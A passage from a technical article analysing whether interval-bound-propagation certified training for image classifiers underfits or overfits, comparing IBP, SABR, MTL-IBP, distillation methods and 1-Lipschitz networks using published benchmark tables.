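| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 1× to 2× | 78.43 → 80.46 | 60.87 → 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 1× to 2× | 47.35 → 47.83 | 34.17 → 33.98 |
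| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 1× to 2× | 50.78 → 51.56 | 34.12 → 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 0.5× to 2× | 24.47 → 25.40 | 18.76 → 19.92 |

Mao and colleagues write that extra width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but their IBP network at 8/255 is an exception. For plain IBP on CIFAR-10, the changes are too small to mean much. When Mao and colleagues repeated IBP training with three random seeds for CTBENCH, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.68 points at 2/255 and 0.28 at 8/255. Doubling the width gained less than that at either radius. The fully connected MNIST networks described earlier gained 12 points from a fourfold widening, but they started with only 100 neurons per layer. The standard seven-layer network has over 10 million parameters, and its size does not seem to limit plain IBP on CIFAR-10. IBP-R, which constrains the network much less, gained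 the most from extra width, as one would expect if the loss, rather than the number of neurons, limits the IBP network.

### How much of the shortfall could be slack?

A network's IBP-certified accuracy on its training set can be low because the network fits the data poorly or because the IBP bounds are loose. How loose the bounds can be depends on τ.

IBP certifies a prediction when the margin exceeds the optimal radius divided by τ. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, Mao and colleagues measured a τ of 0.803 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 0.977 at 8/255. IBP therefore fails to certify a robust image only if its margin is between 1 and about 1.25 times what robustness requires at 2/255, or between 1 and about 1.02 times at 8/255. How many images fall in these ranges depends on the distribution of margins, which τ does not determine.

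On test images the band can hold more than the CTBENCH networks suggest. There, slack was below 2 points at 2/255. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, compared IBP with an almost exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on networks they had trained with IBP:

| Dataset and radius | Certified by IBP (%) | Certified by the stronger verifier (%) | Difference |
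|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.08 | 97.77 | 0.69 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79 | 91.95 | 0.16 |
| SVHN (house numbers), 0.01 | 60.65 | 62.40 | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12 | 50.02 | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56 | 32.04 | 0.48 |

The difference is larger at 2/255, probably because Gowal and colleagues gave the ordinary loss half the weight at the end of training, which puts less emphasis on tight bounds. Even this 6-point difference is small compared with a certified error of 50 points.

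Slack also cannot explain the fall in training accuracy beyond seven layers. τ rises over that range, so IBP should miss fewer robust images in the deeper networks, and the loss of fit is therefore real. In the width series τ falls, so IBP may understate how much the wider networks gained.

### Evidence of overfitting

The main observation on the other side is the overfitting described earlier. Mao and colleagues countered it in CTBENCH by tuning an L1 penalty (proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values) until training and validation performance roughly matched. They do not say which models overfitted or how large the gap was, but the penalties they chose provide some information.

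PGD training needed much stronger penalties than IBP. The chosen penalty was 20 times larger for PGD training than for plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 5 times larger on MNIST and TinyImageNet. At 8/255, PGD training kept a small penalty, while all six certified methods did best with none. This ordering makes sense because IBP multiplies interval radii by the absolute values of the network's weights, so its loss already acts somewhat like an L1 penalty. For the same reason, the penalties only roughly indicate how much each method would overfit without them.

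A more useful test is how an IBP network's test accuracy responds to the weight penalty. The penalty normally makes the training data harder to fit, so if test accuracy rises, the gap between training and test accuracy has probably shrunk. A fall suggests the network was already too constrained. The next table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, from no penalty to the best nonzero penalty CTBENCH tried, with the standard deviation over three seeds for comparison.

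| Dataset and radius | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seed deviation of certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.03 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | +0.02 | +0.26 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | −0.32 | +0.54 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −0.20 | −0.92 | 0.28 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +1.09 | +0.78 | 0.19 |

The clearest sign of overfitting is on TinyImageNet, where the L1 penalty raised both accuracies. A shortage of samples is plausible there, since the dataset has 500 training images for each of its 200 classes, against 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even the smallest penalty lowered certified accuracy by almost a point, as expected if the network is underfitting. At 2/255, the gain could be due to chance. None of the gains is large, but an L1 penalty is a poor substitute for more data, so more data could still produce larger gains.

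Gowal and colleagues report that training at a larger radius than the test radius produces robust models that generalize better. Their MNIST network for a test radius of 0.1 was trained at 0.2. If a network could not fit its training data at 0.1, training at 0.2 should have made matters worse. IBP networks therefore seem to have more capacity than they need on this easy dataset.

Kaulen and colleagues found that a larger training radius also raises the certified accuracy of IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet. These results are harder to interpret because the training radius there mainly controls the trade-off between natural and certified accuracy, so a gain in certified accuracy need not come from a smaller generalization gap.

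### A network can underfit and still have a gap

A network can underfit and still have a generalization gap, because test error is the sum of training error and the gap. In an invented example, an IBP network certifies 64% of its training images and 55% of its test images. Ordinary training can fit nearly all the training images, so by that standard the network underfits badly. Its test error of 45 points consists of 36 points of training error and a 9-point gap.

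Tuning an L1 penalty could make training and test accuracy roughly match, say at 57% and 56%. Test error would fall by only one point, but most of the gap would become training error, leaving 43 points of training error and a 1-point gap. With enough data the penalty would be unnecessary, and if the network could fit the larger dataset as well as the smaller one, test accuracy could approach 64%. Anyone who saw only the tuned network would miss this and conclude that more data could gain at most one point.

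A larger training radius or a heavier weight on the IBP loss can also hide a gap, so the question remains partly open even though the L1 penalty is zero at 8/255.

Held-out data gives a fairer view of generalization, but setting it aside can leave less data for training. Kaulen and colleagues tuned their settings on a validation set made up of a fifth of the training images. Networks trained only on the remainder would have had 40,000 images instead of 50,000. Some of the drop in performance that they attribute to fairer tuning could therefore come from having less training data. If so, that would be weak evidence for the sample-complexity diagnosis.

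### The missing pairs of figures

A table of training and test certified accuracy, by dataset and radius, would answer much of this question. CTBENCH prints no training-set scores. The depth and width study plots training accuracy but prints no training figures alongside its test results. The main results of Gowal and colleagues are test errors, as are those of Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, which introduced the standard initialization for IBP.

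If training and validation performance roughly match, training error can be estimated from CTBENCH's test results. At 2/255, the IBP network's certified accuracy is 55.99% on test images, so its certified error on training images would be around 40% or somewhat more. At 8/255, where test certified accuracy is 35.28%, certified training error would be above 60%. However, Mao and colleagues do not define "roughly" or specify whether they compared natural accuracy, certified accuracy or the loss.

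The missing figures would be easy to produce, since Mao and colleagues have released the trained networks. IBP verification takes about as much computation as two forward passes per image. The full procedure with MN-BaB took only about 5 hours on one graphics card for the 10,000 test images at 8/255, and 36 hours at 2/255. For the 50,000 training images, it would take roughly 26 hours and 7.5 days, respectively.

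### Neurons that switch off

Another possible sign of underfitting is unused capacity. Interval training can tighten its bounds, and so lower the IBP loss, by switching off ReLU neurons, even ones the classifier could have used. If the upper bound on a neuron's input is zero or less, the neuron outputs exactly zero for every allowed perturbation, so its interval has no width, whereas a neuron that stays on passes the full width of its interval to the next layer. Shi and colleagues identified this bias toward inactive neurons and warned that too many of them reduce a network's capacity and block the gradients needed to reactivate them.

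They found that batch normalization, which recentres and rescales the values in each layer, counteracts the bias. In a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 with their other improvements but no batch normalization, 91% of neurons were provably off for a typical input and 7% provably on. With batch normalization, the figures were 76% and 21%. Natural accuracy rose from 42.6% to 48.3% and IBP-certified accuracy from 30.1% to 34.4%. But batch normalization also helps ordinary training, so having fewer neurons off may not explain the whole gain in accuracy.

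The CTBENCH results suggest that inactive neurons are a weaker sign of wasted capacity than they may appear. Mao and colleagues found that even with standard training, only 43% of neurons on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10 were active for an unperturbed input. A neuron that is inactive for one image may be active for another, so a low share of active neurons does not necessarily mean wasted capacity.

On MNIST at perturbation radius 0.1, two newer methods, MTL-IBP and TAPS, switched off more neurons than IBP but were more accurate. TAPS uses IBP bounds for the early layers and an attack for the later ones. MTL-IBP reached 99.18% natural and 98.37% certified accuracy, and TAPS reached 99.16% and 98.52%, compared with 98.87% and 98.26% for IBP.

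At a radius of 0.3 the order reversed, and TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons on than IBP. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more neurons on at the larger radius, although adversarial training did. This fits the other signs of underfitting at 8/255, but it is not strong evidence by itself. Counting the neurons that stay off for every training image would measure lost capacity better.

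### Overfitting to small radii

IBP training usually starts at a radius of zero and raises it gradually to the target, because training at the full radius from the start is unstable. In *Rethinking Training Schedules For Verifiably Robust Networks*, Go, Byun and Kim (2021) argue that this schedule causes "low epsilon overfitting", in which the network adapts too closely to the small early radii and then learns the larger ones badly. Despite the name, this is different from memorizing particular images. If this account is right, the network would fit even its training data poorly at the target radius.

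Go and colleagues show that the problem can affect even a linear classifier, a case that also appears in *Rethinking training schedules for verifiably robust neural networks* (2022), a master's thesis from KAIST. IBP is exact for a single linear layer. The worst-case cross-entropy loss is also convex in the weights, so the optimizer cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. Training first at small radii can slow the classifier's progress, but it cannot change the lowest achievable training loss. A poor fit here would therefore not come from loose bounds or a lack of capacity.

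Their remedy, BatchMix, mixes different radii within each batch of training images. It improved both IBP and CROWN-IBP, a variant that uses tighter linear bounds early in training, on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Other results suggest that time spent at small radii is often useful. Shi and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on TinyImageNet for 80 epochs, or passes through the training data, and lengthened the phase in which the radius increases from 10 epochs to 20. Natural accuracy rose from 24.8% to 25.7%, and certified accuracy barely changed. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP achieved better trade-offs when the early phases were longer than in previous work. Low epsilon overfitting may still occur under some schedules, but it probably doesn't explain most of the lost accuracy.

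Stopping training too early does not explain the poor fit either. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP certified 30.1% of test images after 70 epochs and 33.0% after 160. Gowal and colleagues' original network, which had no batch normalization after most layers, trained for 3,200 epochs and reached 31.6% under the same verifier.

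## Does weaker regularization recover accuracy?

If the IBP loss constrains a network more than robustness requires, a looser loss should raise accuracy. Most recent certified training methods loosen it by using adversarial attacks, and each has a parameter that controls how much the interval bounds influence the loss. A rise in natural accuracy alone would be weak evidence of over-regularization, because giving up robustness has the same effect. If natural and certified accuracy rise together, the stricter loss was reducing accuracy without improving provable robustness.

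### Five ways to loosen the loss

SABR shrinks the region that IBP has to cover. It runs an attack to find a point x_adv where the loss is high, then propagates a small box around that point:

SABR loss = IBP loss over the box of radius λε around x_adv

If the small box would stick out of the allowed region, SABR moves its centre inward. At λ = 1 the box fills the whole region, which gives plain IBP, and at λ = 0 it is a single point, which gives adversarial training.

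MTL-IBP computes the attack loss and the IBP loss separately and averages them:

MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss

CC-IBP uses the same two ingredients but mixes the network's outputs before it computes the loss. If d is again the wrong score minus the correct score,

mixed d = (1 − α) · (d at x_adv) + α · (IBP upper bound on d)

and CC-IBP applies the usual cross-entropy loss to the mixed d. Because that loss curves upward, CC-IBP's value is never above MTL-IBP's at the same α.

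TAPS uses IBP to compute a box for the output of the early layers, then runs an attack inside that box on the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. Changing the number of layers left to the attack adjusts the balance between them. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small box.

IBP-R is adversarial training with the bounds added as a mild penalty. If l and u are the IBP lower and upper bounds on the input of a ReLU neuron,

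IBP-R loss = attack loss + κ · sum over neurons of max(u, 0) · max(−l, 0)

A neuron adds to the penalty only if its interval spans zero, meaning it could be on for some allowed inputs and off for others. Branch-and-bound verifiers split on such neurons, so penalizing them shortens the search. Setting κ = 0 gives adversarial training, but no value of κ gives plain IBP.

De Palma calls a loss "expressive" if adjusting a parameter raises it continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss. SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP are all expressive. In the two-neuron classifier from the introduction to interval bounds, the attack loss was 0.34, the true worst-case loss 0.47 and the IBP loss 0.97. SABR with λ = 0.2 propagates a box of radius 0.1 around the attack point (1.2, 0.2), which gives an upper bound on d of −0.5 and a loss of 0.47, equal to the true value. MTL-IBP reaches the same loss at α = 0.21 and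 CC-IBP at α = 0.29. Nobody knows the true worst-case loss of a real network during training, so people choose the parameter by the certified accuracy it produces.

### Tightness and accuracy on one network

In their study of tightness, Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. One of them is COLT, which attacks regions inside the network and uses no IBP bounds. They measured τ for every method but took the accuracies marked † from earlier papers.

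| Training | Radius | τ | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4† | 60.7† |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2† | 62.0† |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7† | 26.7† |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4† | 27.9† |
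| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At 2/255, SABR gains 12.6 points of natural accuracy and 6.4 points of certified accuracy over IBP. COLT and IBP-R have much lower τ and do better still, though their quoted figures may reflect different verifiers or more tuning. Plain IBP is therefore much less accurate at this radius without being any more provably robust.

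At 8/255, SABR still gains 6 points of natural accuracy, but its certified accuracy is only 0.2 points higher. COLT and IBP-R, which keep τ far lower, have certified accuracy 3 to 4.5 points below IBP's. Here a strict loss does seem to improve certified accuracy, or at least these two methods' ways of relaxing it reduce certified accuracy.

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer network with IBP, SABR and PGD at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. At radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), the regularization that comes with high τ lowered both certified and natural accuracy. At radii of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and above, it raised certified accuracy. The crossover between these radii probably depends on the size of the network, because a verifier can handle a small network even when training has done little to make it easier to verify.

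### Turning the dial within one method

Varying one setting gives a cleaner test than comparing methods, which changes several things at once. Mao and colleagues varied λ in SABR on the seven-layer network at 2/255. As they lowered λ from 1, τ fell sharply and both natural and certified accuracy rose, until τ dropped below 0.5 at λ = 0.4. With STAPS, leaving more layers to the attack also lowered τ and raised both accuracies, but by less, because even its strictest setting is SABR and not plain IBP.

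In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues plotted natural against certified accuracy for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP at 2/255. With each method, loosening the loss improved both accuracies at first, but past an optimum, certified accuracy dropped steeply while natural accuracy kept rising. Melis and colleagues found the same pattern on TinyImageNet when they lowered the IBP weight in their own loss, described below, from 0.05 to 0.0005. Accuracy under attack kept rising after certified accuracy began to fall, so certified accuracy fell because the verifier failed on more images that the attacks could not break.

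Looser training can make verification slower, even at well-chosen settings. In CTBENCH's IBP-trained network at 2/255, random sampling found that 0.97% of neurons could switch on or off within the radius, and IBP bounds showed that at most 1.26% could. For the MTL-IBP network, the figures were 1.53% and 3.42%. Certifying the test set took about 75 hours for the MTL-IBP network, twice as long as for the IBP network. The best setting therefore depends partly on the verifier and its time limit, and a faster verifier would favour looser training.

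For the sweeps, Mao and colleagues trained three-layer SABR networks with three values of λ and many values of ε. Networks with the same propagated radius λε had about the same τ, whatever the full radius ε was, except on MNIST at radii above 0.2. High τ is a by-product of passing large boxes through IBP, so a network trained to resist changes of 8/255 can still have a low τ if the boxes passed through IBP during training are small.

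### Results with equal tuning

Newer methods can look better than IBP simply because their inventors tuned them harder. CTBENCH reduces this problem by tuning every method itself. These are its CIFAR-10 test results, with MN-BaB as the verifier:

| Radius | Training | Dial setting | Natural (%) | Certified (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | – | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
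| 2/255 | TAPS | attack covers 5 of 6 ReLU layers | 74.44 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| 2/255 | SABR | propagated radius 0.3/255 | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | α = 0.01 | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 |
| 8/255 | IBP | – | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| 8/255 | TAPS | attack covers 1 of 6 ReLU layers | 49.96 | 35.25 | 35.69 |
| 8/255 | SABR | propagated radius 5.6/255 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | α = 0.5 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |

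At 2/255, MTL-IBP beats IBP by 8.4 points of certified accuracy and 11.3 points of natural accuracy. At 8/255, the certified gain shrinks to 0.1 points, well within the variation between random seeds, but natural accuracy still rises by 5.8 points. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, MTL-IBP gains 7.9 points of certified accuracy and 9.2 points of natural accuracy. On MNIST, it gains about 0.1 points of certified accuracy at either radius, since IBP already does well there.

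SABR's propagated radius is almost 19 times larger at 8/255 than at 2/255, although the full radius is only four times larger. MTL-IBP's weight on the IBP loss is 50 times larger, rising from 0.01 to 0.5. Even at 0.01, the bounds influence training more than the weight suggests, because the IBP loss is very large when the bounds are loose. The search for these settings was limited, however. For MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues tried only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 at the small radius and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at the large one. For SABR and TAPS, they mostly kept published values.

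Other settings also differed. For the 2/255 test, the SABR network was trained at a radius of 3/255, with part of the weight on the ordinary loss. SABR also multiplied the width of every box after a ReLU by 0.8, which alone cuts the final width to about a quarter over six such layers. MTL-IBP ran its attacks at twice the test radius. The 8.4 points therefore measure the combined benefit of several changes, of which the weaker IBP term is the main one. The wider search by Kaulen and colleagues showed that tuning plain IBP more thoroughly does not close the gap.

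### What the gains mean at 2/255

Adversarial training on the same network gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy could be recovered. At 2/255, IBP's natural accuracy is 21.2 points lower than adversarial training's, and MTL-IBP recovers 11.3 of those points, just over half. The adversarially trained network withstands attacks on 72.41% of test images. If that is roughly the most this architecture could certify, IBP's certified accuracy is 16.4 points short, and MTL-IBP recovers about half of that gap too.

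The gain probably comes from a better fit, although these are all test figures and a smaller generalization gap could also explain it. Loosening a constraint normally widens the gap, and the tuned weight penalties suggest that it did so here. To curb overfitting, CTBENCH chose an L1 penalty for MTL-IBP three times as large as for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and five times as large on TinyImageNet and on MNIST at 0.1. If the gap did not shrink, certified accuracy on the training images must have risen by at least 8.4 points. Nobody has published that figure, but this reasoning suggests that IBP underfits at this radius because its loss is too strict.

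In De Palma's measurements on TinyImageNet at 1/255, an adversarially trained network with no interval bounds in its loss had a certified accuracy of 17.4% on the first 500 test images. CTBENCH's plain IBP network had a certified accuracy of 19.82% on the full test set. The verifiers differ, and the sampling error with 500 images is nearly 2 points. Natural accuracy was 47.18% for the adversarially trained network and 26.77% for the IBP network. IBP training thus lowered natural accuracy by 20 points and may have raised certified accuracy by only a few. CTBENCH reports a certified accuracy of about 0% for adversarial training, but this figure again rests on ten images. With a true certified accuracy of 17.4%, verification would fail on all ten about 15% of the time.

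Networks trained with a weaker loss also begin to overfit. As they fit better, they need a stronger penalty against overfitting, and more data might then have the same effect as the penalty while reducing the fit less. On the same dataset and at the same radius, a network can therefore underfit with one loss and overfit with a weaker one.

### What the gains mean at 8/255

At 8/255, MTL-IBP recovers only 5.8 of the 30.2 points of natural accuracy that IBP loses relative to adversarial training. On the 10,000 test images, it correctly classifies 577 more than IBP but certifies only 13 more. IBP is over-regularized at this radius too, to the extent that MTL-IBP avoids its loss of natural accuracy without certifying less.

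Weaker regularization barely improves certified accuracy. A weak verifier doesn't explain this, because accuracy under attack is also only half a point higher for MTL-IBP than for IBP. PGD training does no better under attack at this radius, but EDAC, a form of adversarial training designed to generalize better, reaches 42.48% on the same network, about 7 points more than certified training has achieved.

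Certification at 8/255 may require strict regularization, in which case most of the constraint is necessary for the proof. Alternatively, these parameters may loosen the loss in the wrong way. They all interpolate between IBP and an attack, and perhaps every setting either constrains the network too much or leaves it impossible to verify. SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at this radius, so the task itself does not impose a limit of 35%, though this does not show that a ReLU network could do as well.

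CTBENCH counted how many of six certified networks succeeded on each CIFAR-10 test image. The networks were trained with the methods in the table, STAPS and CROWN-IBP. At 2/255, all six failed on 23.5% of images. At 8/255, all six failed on 52.1%, so no level of regularization tested worked for more than half the images. Each network failed on about 65% at this radius, and on roughly a quarter of the images some networks succeeded while others failed. Changing the loss therefore affected which images were certified but hardly changed how many.

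### Does high tightness cause the loss?

CTBENCH also plots certified accuracy against τ for its certified networks. At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues report a perfectly negative correlation, with certified accuracy rising as τ falls. The best networks have a τ close to 0. At the large radii, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the pattern is unclear. The most accurate network does not always have the lowest τ, and networks with similar τ can differ considerably in certified accuracy.

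The perfect correlation on MNIST is weaker evidence than it seems, because all six certified accuracies lie within 0.31 points of one another. On CIFAR-10 they span more than 8 points, but even there the correlation holds only among networks trained with interval bounds. Adversarially trained networks have by far the lowest τ, and almost none of their predictions can be certified. Across all methods, certified accuracy first rises and then collapses as τ falls.

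These experiments changed the loss rather than τ directly, so the weaker pressure towards flat functions could explain the gains just as well as the lower τ. The results for four-layer networks at 8/255 suggest that τ explains at most part of the differences in natural accuracy. Natural accuracy rises each time τ falls, but the size of the rise does not track the size of the fall. From IBP to SABR, τ barely moves, from 0.977 to 0.950, and natural accuracy rises by 6 points. From SABR to COLT, τ falls 17-fold and natural accuracy rises by only 3.5 points. From COLT to adversarial training, τ falls 8-fold and natural accuracy rises by 17.6 points. COLT's accuracy comes from another paper, but a difference in tuning is unlikely to explain such an uneven pattern. Something other than tight interval bounds must keep COLT's natural accuracy low at this radius.

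A direct test would be to add a term for τ to an adversarial training loss, raise τ in steps, and check whether training accuracy falls. If accuracy did not fall, the sign restrictions on the weights would matter much less. Over-regularization could still be the right diagnosis, because it only requires that the loss be too strict, whatever the mechanism.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Two papers from 2026 change what the network learns from instead of only weakening the bounds. Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones but nearly impossible to verify, so both papers use distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" while an IBP term keeps the student verifiable. Teacher and student have the same seven-layer architecture and learn from the same images, so the student gets no extra capacity or data.

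De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the two networks' features, which are the activations just before the last layer. It adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss:

CC-Dist loss = CC-IBP loss + β · Σᵢ max{(lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)²}

Here tᵢ is the teacher's i-th feature on the unperturbed image. The values lᵢ and uᵢ mix the student's feature under attack with its IBP lower and upper bounds, using the same weight α as in CC-IBP. At α = 0, the penalty is the squared distance between the student's features under attack and the teacher's clean features. At α = 1, it is an upper bound on that distance for every perturbation within the radius.

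De Palma trained each network six times and reports the means. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, and ImageNet64 is ImageNet with its images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset and radius | Natural (%), CC-IBP → CC-Dist | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 → 81.59 | 69.03 → 70.62 | 63.51 → 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 → 55.18 | 36.06 → 36.40 | 34.89 → 35.05 |
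| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 → 43.86 | 30.00 → 32.30 | 26.45 → 27.61 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 → 28.62 | 16.75 → 18.35 | 13.56 → 14.12 |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap only for the two robustness measures at 8/255. Adding a teacher to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R had similar effects at 2/255, raising natural accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 points. Increasing the distillation weight β at 2/255 steadily raised natural accuracy and accuracy under attack, while certified accuracy rose and then fell.

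Melis and colleagues use the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

AD-CERT loss = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x_adv) + α · IBP loss

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities under attack are from the teacher's on the clean image. This is MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label in the attack term. The change gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", the best score difference between them is ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. With an ordinary label, the attack loss keeps falling as the difference grows without limit.

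Compared with CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network, AD-CERT gains 0.7 points in certified accuracy and 0.4 in natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, it gains 0.4 points in certified accuracy but loses 0.6 in natural accuracy. The clearest difference is on TinyImageNet, where natural accuracy rises from 35.97% to 40.06% and certified accuracy from 27.73% to 28.19%.

Melis and colleagues also ran both distillation methods with the same teacher, code and verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist had higher accuracy under attack than AD-CERT (69.97% vs. 68.38%), but its certified accuracy was only 59.80%, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT. De Palma's own CC-Dist networks had an average certified accuracy of 64.43%. Both studies used the same IBP weight and L1 penalty, so Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference. The comparison shows that a student can easily acquire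 both the teacher's robustness and its resistance to verification.

Both papers mainly report test accuracies, so it is hard to tell whether a teacher improves fit or generalization. There is some evidence for better generalization. De Palma cites earlier work in which a network improved by learning from another of the same architecture, in both ordinary and adversarial training, and attributes the improvement to regularization. Melis and colleagues also trained students on the attack term alone, with no IBP loss. At 2/255 the student reached 73.62% under AutoAttack, 1.2 points above its teacher. The two networks shared an architecture and a training set, so better generalization is a more likely explanation than better fit, though the margin is small.

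A teacher may also improve the fit to the training data. A finite target is easier for the student to match than a hard label, which could leave it more capacity to reduce the IBP term. Comparing certified accuracy on the training images with and without a teacher would separate this effect from better generalization. If the teacher only helps generalization, certified accuracy should stay the same or fall on the training images while rising on the test images.

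Students learn the least from their teachers at 8/255, even though they have the most to gain there. Melis and colleagues' student is 19.9 points below its teacher in natural accuracy at that radius, compared with 9.5 points at 2/255. An underfitting student would show this larger gap, because it could not reproduce the teacher's function while keeping its own bounds tight. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255, since Lipschitz-based networks do better there.

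## Can Lipschitz-constrained networks fit their training data?

Certifiability does not by itself cause underfitting. Some 1-Lipschitz networks, which train without interval bounds, do underfit, but others reach nearly perfect certified accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and still do badly on new ones.

### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that dividing all of a network's scores by the same number changes none of its predictions. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant therefore gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same decision boundary, accuracy and resistance to attack.

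They also prove that, under a mild technical condition, every two-class classifier has the same decision boundary as some 1-Lipschitz function. One such function is the distance from the input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This distance never changes by more than the input moves, however jagged the boundary is. If the two classes are separated by some minimum distance, some 1-Lipschitz network classifies them without error.

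Like the existence theorems for IBP, these results do not bound how large the network must be or guarantee that training will find it. The theorem about networks also assumes a particular limit on the weights. In practice people mostly use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, and there is no equivalent theorem for those. Béthune and colleagues say they have not yet found a function that such networks failed to approximate.

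Their experiment with random labels is more direct evidence. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, with random ones and trained a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network with two hidden layers. With a cross-entropy loss, the network fit the random labels of 99.9% of the training images and certified 38.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), the usual benchmark radius for these networks. With a loss that rewards large margins directly, it fit 99.8% and certified 91%. Test accuracy was 1%, which is chance. So a certifiable network can robustly memorize a training set with random labels.

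### How the loss sets the fit

If 1-Lipschitz networks can fit so well, why do people often find that they don't? Béthune and colleagues blame the loss. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the cross-entropy loss with temperature τ is

loss = ln(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x)))

Most software sets τ to 1. This hardly matters in an ordinary network, because training can enlarge the scores by enlarging the weights. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot do that, so τ determines how much fitting a difficult example reduces the loss.

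Here is a small example. Nine positive training examples sit at x = 0 and one negative example sits at x = 0.5. A 1-Lipschitz function can take values at these two places that differ by at most 0.5. Minimizing the total loss under that constraint gives the following values, where the certified radius of a correct prediction is the size of f:

| τ | f(0) | f(0.5) | Natural training accuracy | Certified at radius 0.2 | Certified at radius 0.3 |
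|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | 1.76 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.37 | −0.13 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.26 | −0.24 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At τ = 1, the best function misclassifies the lone negative example and gives the nine positive ones large margins. This looks like a lack of capacity, but the same set of functions contains one that fits all ten examples. The best function classifies the negative example correctly only when τ exceeds 2 · ln 17, or about 5.7. At very high τ, the boundary moves close to the midpoint, where both groups have a certified radius close to 0.25, so the nine positive examples lose their certificates at radius 0.3. τ = 1 may still be the better choice if the negative example is mislabelled, because the function should then ignore it.

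Béthune and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network without augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training images). These are test accuracies when they trained on 5,000 images and on all 50,000:

| τ | Natural (%), 5,000 → 50,000 images | Certified at ℓ2 36/255 (%), 5,000 → 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38.7 → 40.6 | 35.2 → 37.0 |
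| 1 | 47.8 → 51.0 | 39.8 → 43.3 |
| 2 | 50.3 → 56.8 | 38.6 → 44.6 |
| 4 | 50.5 → 62.1 | 34.0 → 42.9 |
| 8 | 49.1 → 62.8 | 26.2 → 30.8 |

At τ = 0.25, ten times as much data adds less than 2 points to either natural or certified accuracy, as expected of an underfitting network. At τ = 4, it adds nearly 12 points of natural and 9 points of certified accuracy. The temperature with the best certified accuracy also rises from 1 to 2, so fitting more closely works better with more data. The same architecture can therefore match either diagnosis, depending on the temperature, which many people never change.

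A theorem in the same paper shows that, for a fixed Lipschitz constant and a loss like the one above, the lowest achievable training loss converges to the lowest achievable test loss as the number of examples grows. Unconstrained networks have no such guarantee. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, and it applies to the loss, not the accuracy.

### The evidence for underfitting

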